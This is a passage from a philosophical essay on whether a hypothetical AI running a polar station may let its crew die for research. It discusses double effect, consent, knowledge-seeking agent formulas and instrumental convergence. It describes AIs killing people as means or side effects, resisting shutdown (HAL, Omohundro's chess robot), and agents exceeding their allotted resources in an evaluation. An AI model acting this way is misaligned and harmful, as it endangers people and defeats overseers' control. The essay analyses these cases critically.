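The philosopher Hans Jonas thought there was a deeper reason for the rules. His "Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects" (1969) distinguishes between saving a society from disaster and improving it. Jonas considered improvement good but optional, unless the present state of things is intolerable. He thought future generations have no right to new cures, though they do have a right to inherit a planet that their ancestors have not plundered. In his view, a society can survive slow progress against disease, but it would be in real danger if a ruthless pursuit of progress wore away its moral values.

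So researchers may ask people to take risks for the sake of knowledge, but can't claim that people owe it to them. Jonas thought they should ask scientists first, because volunteers make the research their own project by understanding and sharing its aim, and scientists do this best. Next come others with the education and freedom to make a real choice. People who are poor, dependent or captive should come last, although they are often the easiest to recruit. The Tuskegee researchers roughly reversed this order by recruiting poor men.

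Fethe (1993), in *Beyond voluntary consent*, defends Jonas's claim that people generally have no duty to volunteer, but disputes his rule about who should be asked first. The rule could put patients with a fatal disease first, because they may identify most strongly with research into it, even though they may be too desperate to refuse.

At the station, Jonas's argument supports asking the crew, who presumably care about polar research and can understand the AI's research question. If they declined, the AI would have to accept that, because the world can do without a better theory of ice. But Jonas made an exception for widespread medical emergencies, so his argument is weakest if many people will die without the answer.

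### Using someone merely as a means

Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), seems to protect the crew even then. It requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because anyone who posts a letter uses the mail carrier as a means, and does nothing wrong. It is hard to say what distinguishes this ordinary use from the kind Kant prohibited.

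Onora O'Neill argues in "Between Consenting Adults" (1985) that people use someone merely as a means if they act on a plan to which that person could not, in principle, consent. Deception and coercion are the main examples. Nobody can agree to a plan that depends on their not knowing about it, and a person under coercion has no real opportunity to refuse. Samuel Kerstein proposes a related test in *How to Treat Persons* (2013), which is whether the user can reasonably believe that the other person can stop the use by withholding agreement. The men at Tuskegee could not meaningfully do this, since they didn't know what they would have been refusing, and the crew in version 1 can't either.

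Derek Parfit emphasized the attitude of the one who uses another as a means. In *On What Matters* (2011), he compared two scientists who experiment on animals. One uses whatever methods work best, however much pain they cause, while the other uses only painless methods, knowing that they are less effective. Both use the animals as a means, but only the first uses them merely as a means, because concern for the animals limits what the second will do. By this standard, the AI in version 1 is like the first scientist, because it would not accept even a slightly worse chance of an answer to spare the crew.

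None of these accounts straightforwardly covers version 2, because the AI there does not use the crew. It still violates the other half of Kant's formula, which requires treating people as ends. The doctrine of double effect addresses whether the difference between using people and disregarding them should affect the verdict.

### When the answer would save a thousand people

Suppose the AI's answer would save 1,000 people who are otherwise certain to die. In version 1, diverting the power gives a 0.62 chance of the answer, so it saves 620 people on average, with 1.24 expected deaths. Waiting saves 20 on average, with 0.04 expected deaths. In version 2, diverting saves all 1,000, again with 1.24 expected deaths, and waiting saves nobody.

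A consequentialist, who judges actions only by how good their results are, would conclude that the AI should divert the power in both versions. This position isn't callous, because far more people would die if the AI refused to act. If the rule against killing exists because lives matter, it seems odd to keep to it when hundreds of people would die as a result.

The consequentialist can also borrow the Kantian idea of possible consent. Suppose none of the 1,002 people whose lives are at stake in version 2 knows whether they will be one of the two crew members or one of the 1,000. Each has a 99.8% chance of dying if the AI waits, and about a 0.1% chance if it diverts the power. Everyone would have good reason to choose diverting, including the two who turn out to be on the station. Parfit took Kant to mean that people must be able to consent *rationally*, and on that reading the formula does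 not obviously protect the crew.

One reply is that the two crew members do know who they are, so the AI could ask what they agree to now. Working out what they would have agreed to without knowing who they were is a poor substitute. This is a good objection to skipping the request, but it leaves open what to do if the crew refuse.

Another problem is that the calculation can justify deaths very easily. In version 1, diverting the power raises the chance of an answer by 0.60 and the expected deaths by 1.20, so it breaks even if there is a 1 in 500 chance that the answer would save the 1,000 people. Researchers who believe in their work can nearly always persuade themselves of a chance that small, and the doctors at Tuskegee could have done so every year for forty years. Consequentialists can accept this point. Many favor strict rules against killing for this reason, and because patients would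 avoid hospitals if doctors were free to sacrifice them.

In the remaining case, diverting the power is certain to save the 1,000 lives, nothing else would save them, and the crew have refused. A strict Kantian would still forbid the diversion. Others hold that rights against harm give way once enough lives are at stake, but they don't agree on how many, and any particular number looks arbitrary. At roughly 800 lives saved for each extra death, it would not be unreasonable to judge the sacrifice permissible, but that judgment would require much better evidence of the benefit than researchers usually have before they know the answer.

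Even this would not be a defense of the AI, which would still have diverted the power if the answer had saved nobody. Saving 1,000 lives might justify the decision of someone who was trying to save them, but it can't have been the AI's reason, because its score includes neither those lives nor the crew's.

### What a knowledge-seeking machine maximizes

*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) precisely defines a machine of this kind, an agent whose only goal is to gather as much information about the unknown world as possible. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses about how the world works and a probability for each, and it updates the probabilities after every observation. Its score is how much its uncertainty falls.

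*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives the formula. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, *H*, which in bits is:

*H* = −Σ *w* log₂ *w*

Here *w* is the probability of a hypothesis, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. The information gained from an observation is *H* before it minus *H* after it. Since the agent doesn't know in advance what it will observe, it averages over the possibilities:

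expected gain from action *a* = Σ P(*e* given *a*) × (*H* before − *H* after observing *e*)

The sum now runs over every observation *e* that might follow the action.

Suppose an agent like this runs the station in version 1 and has two theories about how cold kills, each with probability 0.5, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. If the crew die, it will learn from its instruments which theory is right, and its uncertainty will fall to 0. If they survive, it will learn nothing about the theories. Diverting the power therefore has an expected gain of 0.62 × 1 = 0.62 bits, and waiting has 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 bits. These are the original scores of 62 and 2 divided by 100, so the agent diverts the power.

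The formula contains probabilities of hypotheses and observations, with no term for anybody's life. A person can affect the score only by changing what the agent is likely to learn. This can work in the crew's favor because the full version of the agent looks ahead. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) defines the agent's value as the information it expects over its whole remaining lifetime. Suppose the crew would provide another *x* bits on an unrelated subject if they lived. Diverting the power would then be worth 0.62 + 0.38*x*, and waiting would be worth 0.02 + 0.98*x*. The two are equal when *x* is 1. The agent spares the crew if it would learn more from them alive than from their deaths, but once it has collected those *x* bits, it no longer has that reason to spare them.

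An earlier version of the agent had a flaw that would accidentally have made it less dangerous. It sought observations to which it assigned a low probability, so it could treat noise as knowledge. Orseau explained in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that this agent might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". Eight random black or white dots would be worth 8 bits to it, far more than anything the crew could offer in the example. They are worth 0 bits to the 2013 agent because they don't help it choose between hypotheses.

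Orseau pointed out another advantage of knowledge as a goal: a machine can't fake it. An agent designed to maximize a reward signal may take control of the signal and ignore everything else. An agent designed to learn gains nothing by planting information in the world, since it would already know what it had planted, so it has to keep investigating. Scientists would welcome this property, but people who are good sources of data have less reason to, because the agent may keep investigating them.

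Nobody could build exactly this agent, because in its most general form it considers every environment that a computer could simulate, and no computer could complete that calculation. Researchers have tested simplified versions in small artificial worlds, such as a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. Modern AI systems acquire their goals through training and may not maximize anything so simple. The agent is useful mainly because it shows what follows from pursuing only knowledge. A reward-seeking agent would treat people no better if its reward left them out. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, knowledge-seeking agents differ from the corresponding reward-seeking ones only in their utility functions.

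### Minsky's machine and the Riemann hypothesis

A machine may also seek knowledge that has nothing to do with people's lives or deaths. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* credits the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with a thought experiment about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. An AI told to prove it might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a larger version in which the machine converts the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. The entry attributes the idea only "possibly" to Minsky.

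This is version 2 on a much larger scale. The machine has no use for anyone's death, but people occupy land and consume electricity that it could use for the proof. Even a small expected benefit could motivate it. An agent that is 99% sure of an answer still has about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, and if nothing else counts, reducing that uncertainty is enough reason to build another computer.

The Riemann hypothesis now has a proof, and finding it did not require destroying the Earth. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof developed with the company's AI, Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified it as correct the next day. The proof is about 17 million lines long. According to Techno-Science's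 *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the work took about six weeks, with Alpöge steering the search and Claude proposing and developing the arguments.

Minsky therefore overestimated how much computing power the problem needed. His argument still holds, because it concerns a machine with a single goal and no limits on how it pursues it, whereas Claude had a human collaborator and a task that came to an end. The argument also doesn't depend on a shortage of computing power. AI agents have already gone beyond the resources that people gave them, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform during an evaluation in July 2026.

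### Would a curious machine keep people because they are interesting?

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity would make an AI safe. When he launched his company xAI in July 2023, he proposed to make its AI "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would favor humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", and contrasted Earth with the far less interesting Mars. Musk preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, partly because someone would have to decide whose morality to use and partly because he feared that an AI given a detailed moral code might adopt the opposite one.

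In terms of the station, Musk was betting that *x* is large. The bet has some merit, because people are hard to predict and keep producing new things to learn about, and killing them is irreversible. An agent that doesn't know what it will want to find out later has a reason not to destroy its sources. Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent avoids inescapable traps, so it takes some care not to cut itself off from future knowledge.

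The writer Scott Alexander replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually fare badly. An AI that finds people interesting might find their suffering as interesting as their happiness. It might let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group, or dissect a few thousand people and then run simulations. Alexander added that the AI would eventually learn what it wanted to know. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of very contented rats, but after seeing what happened they went back to other experiments, including timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

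Musk's argument is weakest where it moves from "interesting" to "worth keeping alive and well". *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. An AI choosing how to use a planet would compare what it could learn from people with what else it could learn using the same resources. Even if people were very informative, the argument would fail unless they were more informative than any alternative, and more informative free than in captivity.

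Alexander also doubted that anyone could make a maximally curious AI on purpose. Training rewards behavior that looks curious, and many different goals could produce that behavior. The AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and an empty solar system would suit that goal. Or it might value complexity, and random noise is more complex than people are. The 2013 agent doesn't value noise because its designers wrote the right formula, but developers who train a system by reward can't specify its goal directly. Alexander's last objection was that if an AI that follows orders starts vivisecting people, its owner can tell it to stop, while an AI built to pursue curiosity might not obey.

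He did not object to curiosity itself, and thought understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI as one goal among several. That seems right. Human scientists are curious too, and most of them don't kill anyone for knowledge, because they also care about other things and work under rules like the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki.

Musk might answer that an AI which kept people safe in order to study them would, in effect, value them. But it would be interested in what they could reveal, and would accept any substitute that revealed more. Interest can itself be a threat. In 1844, fishermen off Iceland killed the last known breeding pair of great auks, a large flightless seabird, for a dealer who wanted specimens because the birds had become rare.

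The men at Tuskegee were objects of study for forty years. According to the CDC timeline, they got free medical examinations, free meals and burial insurance in return. The researchers had good reason to pay for the burials, since they wanted to perform autopsies. They kept track of the men and plainly thought them valuable, but treating them with penicillin would have spoiled the data.

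## Whether it matters that a death was a means or a side effect

The researchers at Tuskegee needed the men they studied, whereas the AI in version 2 of the polar station has no use for its crew. The doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to explain why this difference might matter. According to the doctrine, causing a death as a side effect of pursuing a good end can be permissible even where causing it as a means to that end would be wrong.

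The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas. He argued in the thirteenth century that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Later Catholic writers turned this into a general test. In Joseph Mangan's version, from 1949, a person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

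1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good effect.
4. There is a "proportionately grave reason" for permitting the bad effect.

Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that people who foresee that they will cause harm must also try to reduce it, even if this means taking more risk themselves or giving up some of the benefit.

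Version 1 fails this test. Moving electricity is neutral enough, but the deaths are the means by which the AI gets its answer, and under the formal definition of intent it also intended them. Traditional Catholic versions of the doctrine forbid this, however valuable the answer is.

In version 2 the deaths don't help measure the ice, and the AI doesn't intend them. If the measurement counts as a good effect, version 2 meets the first three conditions. It fails on proportion, because a better theory of ice is not a grave enough reason to add 1.20 expected deaths. It also fails Walzer's requirement. Suppose the AI could run its instruments at low power, which would cut the crew's chance of dying from 0.62 to 0.02 and its own chance of an answer from 1 to 0.99. That option scores 99, so the AI would still choose the one that scores 100. The AI also takes no precautions like those the laws of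 war require of an army that expects to harm civilians, such as warning them where possible and moving them out of the way.

Under the doctrine of double effect, a death is not excused merely because it was a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor may foresee the death without intending it, but nobody would think the treatment justified.

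On the original facts, the doctrine forbids both versions, whether the deaths are a means or a side effect. The distinction matters only when the benefit is large. If the answer would save 1,000 people, that is a grave enough reason to divert the power in version 2, but version 1 remains forbidden. Less strict forms of the doctrine would allow version 1 too, but only for a bigger benefit than version 2 needs, and it is not clear how much bigger. Even if the answer would save 1,000 people, the doctrine would clear only someone who was trying to save them.

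### The trolley and the loop

Philippa Foot introduced the trolley case in 1967, and Judith Thomson gave it its best-known form. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In another version, the bystander is on a footbridge and can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man in front of it. Most people think it is permissible to pull the lever but not to push the man. Double effect offers an explanation. The man's body stops the trolley, so hitting him is the means of saving the five. The death on the side track is a side effect, because pulling the lever would save the five even if that track were empty.

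The loop case challenges this explanation. The loop leads back to the main track, so hitting the person on it is the means of saving the five, although the bystander pulls the same lever and the same number of people die. Thomson found it hard to believe that a bit of extra track could make a major moral difference. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that people typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in the loop case.

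In a large online study published in 2007, Marc Hauser and colleagues found that about 85% of participants thought it permissible to turn the trolley onto the side track, and about 12% thought it permissible to push the man off the footbridge. The study also included two loop cases. When a man's body stopped the trolley, 56% approved of turning it. When a heavy object behind the man stopped it, making his death a side effect, 72% approved. Making the death a means therefore lowered approval by 16 points when little else changed, compared with a 73-point difference between the lever and the footbridge. People seem to give the distinction some weight, but most of the reaction to the footbridge probably comes from something else, such as having to push the victim by hand.

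Version 1 resembles the loop case in the trolley problem, and version 2 resembles the lever case. But in the station as first described, getting the answer would not save anyone. If it would save 1,000 people, anyone who accepts pulling the lever to save five people, even though it kills one, should find version 2 easy to accept.

Thomson changed her mind about the lever in "Turning the Trolley" (2008), where she imagined that the bystander could also steer the trolley onto himself. She argued that he doesn't have to do this, but that if he would refuse to, he may not sacrifice a stranger instead. By the same argument, an operator who would not accept a 0.62 chance of his own death may not impose that chance on the crew, even to save a thousand people.

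### Using people and getting them out of the way

Warren Quinn tried to explain what is wrong with harming people as a means in "Actions, Intentions, and Consequences" (1989). He considered cases where an agent deliberately involves someone because their involvement serves the agent's purpose. The agent either benefits from the victim's presence or removes an obstacle that the victim presents. Quinn thought that benefiting from someone's presence was harder to justify, because it forces that person to serve someone else's ends.

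It helps to ask how well the agent would have done if the victim had not been there. Suppose that in an "obstacle version" of the station, the AI measures ice and needs no extra power, but the crew plan to switch off its instruments. The AI cuts the heating to stop them, and it gets its answer only if they die. Cutting the heating is worth 62 and waiting is worth 2, exactly as in version 1. The two cases come apart only if the station is empty:

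| | Best score with the crew there | Best score with nobody there |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1: needs the deaths as data | 62 | 0 |
| Obstacle version: needs the crew gone | 62 | 100 |
| Version 2: the deaths make no difference | 100 | 100 |

HAL is an example of the obstacle version, since it kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. The Japanese factory robot would be another example if it really had treated the worker as a threat.

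An operator could make version 2 harmless by evacuating the crew, and the AI would have no reason to interfere. In version 1, the AI would have a reason to keep the crew there, or to get a new crew after the first had died.

Quinn's ranking is less convincing. It fits self-defense, where the person in the way is also attacking. But the station's crew are entitled to switch off the instruments, and killing them to prevent that seems no better than killing them to get data.

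### How close is cooling to killing?

The defense that the AI in version 1 intended only to cool the crew's bodies raises what philosophers call the problem of closeness. In Foot's example, cavers with dynamite are trapped behind a fat man stuck in the only exit. She thought it would be ridiculous for them to claim that they intended only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him. Jonathan Bennett later observed that even a bomber who wants to terrorize a population doesn't strictly need civilians to be dead, only to seem dead until the war ends.

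Foot's own answer was that some effects are too close to what an agent intends to count as separate from it. William FitzPatrick made this more precise in 2006 by asking whether the intended event *constitutes* the harm or only causes it. Blowing a man to pieces constitutes killing him. By this test, the deaths in version 1 are intended as long as the AI's question is about death itself. If it only needed readings from a body at 14°C, the cold would cause death without constituting it, since cooling a body that far does not always kill. In 1999 doctors in Norway revived a skier, Anna Bågenholm, whose temperature had fallen to 13.7°C. A small change to the research question would therefore turn an intended killing into a side effect, with no change in what happens to the crew.

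Another repair is to count practically certain side effects as intended, as the legal idea of indirect intent does. The cavers would then count as intending to kill, but so would Strategic Bomber, whom the doctrine was supposed to treat differently from Terror Bomber, and the station's AI still would not.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose treating two events as one if the agent can't imagine them happening separately. This is awkward to apply to machines, because an AI with a detailed model of the human body might represent cooling and death separately, and so be judged more leniently than a cruder system that did the same thing.

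Quinn dropped the requirement that the agent intend the harm itself. On his view, it is enough that the AI deliberately involves the crew in the cooling for its own purposes and that they are harmed as a result. This settles version 1 without any argument about where cooling ends and death begins, but it also makes many acceptable acts suspect. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation deliberately involves the patient in it, and a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades deliberately involves himself. Double effect can no longer explain why these acts are permissible, so the explanation has to come from something else, such as consent or the patient's own good.

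That drawback is probably acceptable here, because consent matters in research anyway and Quinn's version makes the verdict depend less on exactly how a machine represents harm. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear resolution of the philosophical problem has emerged.

Someone judging a real case also has to watch for bias in how they describe it. Suppose a person diverts a trolley onto a worker to save a rare wildflower. Many people would be tempted to say he intended the worker's death, though they would call the same death a side effect if he had been saving five people. They seem to decide that the act was wrong before they describe the death as intended. Asking a chatbot to classify the death may not help. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language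 model into a usable one, made every model tested more prone to this kind of bias, judging harmful side effects to be more intentional than helpful ones.

### Thomson and Scanlon's objection

The argument so far assumes that an agent's intention can affect what it is permitted to do. Thomson denied this. In "Self-Defense" (1991), she imagined a pilot ordered to bomb a town with a munitions factory and a children's hospital, who asks whether he may drop the bombs. She thought it would be very odd to tell him that this depends on what he would be intending. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and he can't learn about them by examining his own intentions.

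Her 1999 article on physician-assisted suicide contains a more troubling case. A dying patient is in terrible pain, and the only drug that will relieve it will also kill her. The only doctor available would give it to her because he wants her dead. If his intention makes the injection impermissible, she has to go on suffering, and Thomson thought that could not be right. (Specialists in palliative care have repeatedly pointed out that properly managed opioids rarely hasten death, but the argument works with an imaginary drug.)

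T. M. Scanlon developed the objection in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). In his view, whether an act is permissible depends on the reasons for and against it, which are usually facts about the situation. The agent's own reasons affect how well the agent made the decision, what the act means to other people, and what it reveals about the agent's character. On this view, terror bombing is wrong because demoralizing the enemy is not the kind of reason that can justify killing civilians, whatever the pilot is thinking. Scanlon accepted that intentions can matter indirectly, because they help to predict what a person will do next.

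One reply from defenders of double effect is that Thomson misdescribes how people decide. When a pilot decides what to do, he also decides what to do it for, rather than discovering his intention by looking inward. He can therefore sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs *in order to* kill the children. Matthew Hanser argued in 2005 that judgments of permissibility are about a person's acting for particular reasons, not about a movement considered apart from those reasons. On this view the doctor may give the drug to relieve the pain but not to kill the patient. That answers the charge of absurdity, but defenders who accept it concede a good deal. If everyone in the room should want the injection to go ahead, it matters less that the doctor acts impermissibly in giving it.

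Thomas Nagel gave a different defense in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He argued that an agent that aims at harm, even as a means, lets harm guide what it does, and has to adjust and try again if the first attempt fails. This is true of the AI in version 1, which has a reason to put out the crew's stove, but not of the AI in version 2. Scanlon could reply that this only shows why such an agent is dangerous, which is a matter of prediction. But Nagel also thought there was something perverse in pursuing what one ought to avoid, even once, with no chance of a second attempt.

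Defenders can also point to discrimination. An employer may turn down an applicant for many reasons, but not because of her race, so here the reason does seem to make the act wrong. Scanlon allowed that the meaning of an act affects its permissibility in cases like this, but he did not think that killing was one of them.

Thomson and Scanlon seem to have the better argument about whether the power should have been diverted. The crew's claim not to freeze is no weaker if the AI was interested in ice. Thomson and Scanlon have more trouble explaining why demoralizing the enemy can't justify killing civilians, even if it would shorten the war and save more lives. A natural answer is that the plan works through the deaths, which is very close to the idea behind double effect. They can still reply that this depends on how the plan works, not on anyone's state of mind.

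### What each side implies for a machine

If Thomson and Scanlon are right, an investigator can judge the decision at the station without knowing whether the AI has a mind. Two lives outweighed a measurement, so nobody could have been justified in diverting the power. A system with no mind can do what must not be done, but that doesn't mean it has broken a duty, any more than an avalanche has. It may be clearer to say that its designers should not have built a machine that would make that choice.

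If the defenders are right, it matters whether the AI has intentions. Ward and colleagues define intention only in terms of what a system models and how it chooses. On a definition like theirs, the AI in version 1 intended the deaths, and the doctrine applies to it much as it would to a person. But if having intentions requires consciousness or understanding, a mindless AI intends nothing. The ban on intending harm would then not apply to a machine that causes deaths to use them as data, which is hard to accept.

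Defenders of double effect could escape this result by relying on Mangan's condition that the bad effect must not be the means to the good one. In version 1 the answer comes from the deaths, whether or not a mind is involved. This seems the most promising way to apply double effect to machines. It also brings the doctrine much closer to the views of Thomson and Scanlon, because it makes the verdict depend on causes in the world.

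Intention is hardest to judge in machines that don't predict what their actions will do. A "model-free" reinforcement learning agent is one such machine, and learns from rewards which actions to take. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such an agent can still intend outcomes, and suggests a test based on disappointment. Many of these agents store an estimate of the reward they can expect from each situation, so an investigator could check which outcomes fall short of it. If such an agent had learned to run the station in version 1, the crew's survival would bring less reward than it had estimated, whereas in version 2 their survival would not affect the reward. The test could distinguish the two versions even if nothing inside the machine represented death.

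### Can a machine act for the wrong reasons?

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) asked what would be wrong with an autonomous weapon that chose its targets as well as any human soldier. They imagined two soldiers who kill only legitimate targets. One is motivated by racial hatred, and the other is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral considerations. Most people would be uneasy about sending either to war, even if their conduct were faultless. An autonomous weapon, they argue, resembles the sociopath because a machine can't treat anything as a reason and therefore can't kill for the right reason.

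Purves and colleagues do not treat this as decisive. Other considerations could outweigh it, such as the weapon making far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They also accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to spare civilians would face a moral objection that an ordinary landmine doesn't, because only the one able to spare civilians chooses whom to kill. That landmine might still be the better weapon overall.

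*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* replies that a weapon which can't act for the right reason can't act for the wrong one either, which may make it preferable to soldiers who will only probably act for the right reason. Simpson (2024) also rejects the argument as unsound in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*. Others doubt that machines are as unable to respond to reasons as the argument assumes. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* points out that a useful military robot would have to tell combatants from noncombatants, as a human soldier must, and respond appropriately when people blame it. Purves and Jenkins have since developed the objection with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, which emphasizes a machine's inability to understand the value of a human life.

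Thomson and Scanlon would presumably say that the soldier's hatred counts against the soldier and not against the killing. Even someone who rejects their view should hesitate to apply the right-reasons argument to the station. If machines can't act for reasons, the AI in version 1 didn't kill the crew for a bad one. The objection would then apply to whoever put the AI in charge of the heating. But it would apply equally to them if the AI had kept the crew warm because its score rewarded that, so the objection can't explain what is especially bad about version 1.

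### Whether machines draw the distinction themselves

A machine might be able to apply double effect whether or not it has intentions. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) sets the doctrine out in formal logic so that a computer can check an action against it. A check like this should reject the AI's plan in versions 1 and 2, if its designers had given it a way to measure harm. It would approve the plan in version 3, because the crew don't appear in the AI's model.

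There is little good evidence on whether language models draw the distinction without such a check. Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, tested ten small and medium-sized models. All ten pulled the lever in over 90% of runs, but nine mostly declined to push the man, even under instructions that required it. This looks like double effect, but pushing also involves physical contact, which may explain the refusals. The wording of the prompt also matters a great deal. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found that four older OpenAI models almost always endorsed pulling the lever when the prompt described the case in full or asked whether it was "morally permissible". Their approval of pushing the man ranged from 0% to 92%, depending on the model and the prompt. A better test would vary the role of the death while keeping physical contact the same.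 Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, built a set of dilemmas that allows this comparison.

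## How indifference to life differs from intent to kill

The doctrine of double effect classifies deaths by the part they play in an agent's plan, not by how much the agent would have given up to prevent them. Two officers may accept the same civilian deaths as a side effect, one after looking hard for another target and the other without a thought. People who discuss dangerous machines often confuse the part a death plays in the plan with how much the agent cared about preventing it, and wrongly conclude that a machine without malice can't have meant to kill.

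### Putting a number on care

An agent's weight on life is how much of its goal it would give up to prevent one death. Call this *w*, and measure it in the same points as the answer. The AI at the polar station then scores each option as follows:

score = 100 × probability of getting the answer − *w* × expected deaths

In version 2, where the AI measures ice, diverting the power makes the answer certain and leads to 1.24 expected deaths, so it scores 100 − 1.24*w*. Waiting gives no answer and 0.04 expected deaths, so it scores −0.04*w*. Diverting adds 1.2 expected deaths and 100 points, so the AI diverts whenever *w* is below 100 ÷ 1.2, or about 83.3.

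In the original case, *w* is 0. If *w* were 50, diverting would score 38 and waiting −2, so the AI would still divert and the crew would be no safer. If *w* were 90, diverting would score −11.6 and waiting −3.6, so the AI would leave the heating on.

A negative *w* represents malice, zero represents indifference, and a value between 0 and 83.3 represents some care, but too little to change what happens to the crew. The threshold rises with the value of the answer. If the answer were worth 1,000 points, the AI would leave the heating on only if *w* were above 833. A finite weight is not wrong in itself. Road engineers accept some deaths that they could prevent at enormous cost, and they are not generally considered indifferent.

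In version 1, where the AI needs the deaths as data, *w* is also 0, but the AI intends the deaths. An AI can therefore intend deaths without malice. It can also intend them without being indifferent to life. Diverting gains only 60 points in version 1, so the threshold there is 50. An AI with a weight of 40 would score diverting at 12.4 and waiting at 0.4, and would divert. If the deaths were going to happen anyway, waiting would also score 12.4, so by the formal test the AI would still intend them. It would kill reluctantly, much as Terror Bomber would have if he had grieved for the children.

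Malice, however, does involve intent. If *w* were −10 in version 2, diverting would score 112.4. Guaranteeing the answer would raise the score for waiting to only 100.4, so the answer would no longer fully explain the choice to divert. The deaths would be part of the AI's reason for acting.

An investigator can separate these cases in a simulation by offering the AI a safe route, which leaves the heating on and gives the same chance of an answer. In version 1, the safe route might be a set of records from earlier deaths. If the AI loses one point by taking the safe route, an indifferent AI turns it down, while an AI with a weight of 50 accepts. In version 2, an AI with that weight would give up as many as 60 points, so dividing the most points an AI will give up by 1.2 gives its weight. If the safe route instead comes with a bonus of one point, an indifferent AI takes it, while an AI with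 a weight of −10 refuses any bonus below 12 points. Offering the safe route with no penalty or bonus is less informative, because an indifferent AI would score the two routes equally and might choose either.

| | Role of the deaths | Weight per death | Behavior that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | Wanted for their own sake | Below 0 | Refuses the safe route even with a small bonus |
| Version 1 | Means | 0 | Takes the bonus but won't pay a point for safety; stops paying to divert if the deaths are guaranteed |
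| Version 2 | Side effect | 0 | Takes the bonus but won't pay a point for safety; still pays to divert if the deaths are guaranteed |
| Version 2 with too little care | Side effect | Between 0 and 83.3 | Pays something for the safe route, but diverts if there isn't one |
| Version 2 with enough care | None, because it waits | Above 83.3 | Gives up the answer |

### Not bothering to find out

Version 3 is missing from the table because its AI doesn't know the station has a crew. Ignorance is normally an excuse, but it can also result from indifference.

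Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that two people are in the building, and it can check before it acts. With a weight of 200, the AI would divert if it couldn't check, and would score 75.2 on average. If it could check, it would wait when it found people and divert when it didn't, which raises its average score by 14 points to 89.2. With a weight of 50, it would divert whatever it found, so checking would add nothing to its score. An agent that cares too little about people's lives to change its plans has no reason to find out whether those plans endanger anyone, so its ignorance is a poor excuse.

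Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested a similar choice. Four models decided whether to deploy something and could first look at safety evidence, which was harder to retrieve in some cases than in others. Claude Opus 4.8 looked almost every time, and OpenAI's o3 skipped the evidence most often. The models mostly justified their choices by expected value. They were deterred mainly by the effort of retrieving the evidence and the risk that it would reduce the gains from deploying, rather than by the duty to fix any problem they found. An agent that gave little weight to safety would behave in much this way, but so would one that thought the danger was remote.

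### Why a machine might be indifferent by default

A designer who writes "100 points for the answer" gives everything else a weight of zero, perhaps without noticing. Steve Omohundro made a similar argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), claiming that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions. The robot could win more games by staying switched on and gaining computing power, so it would resist shutdown and acquire resources regardless of anyone else's safety.

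In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not value human life. He also argued that a few intermediate goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, help with nearly all final goals, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis. Together, these claims imply that a machine could come into conflict with people whatever it was built to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that an AI need not hate people to have another use for the atoms in their bodies.

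The argument is strongest for a machine whose designer writes its goal from scratch, which is not how language models are built. Developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing, most of which assumes that people's lives matter, and then on human judgments of good behavior, so their goals are not a random draw from all possible goals. A model asked to measure ice would very probably infer that the person asking didn't want the crew to freeze.

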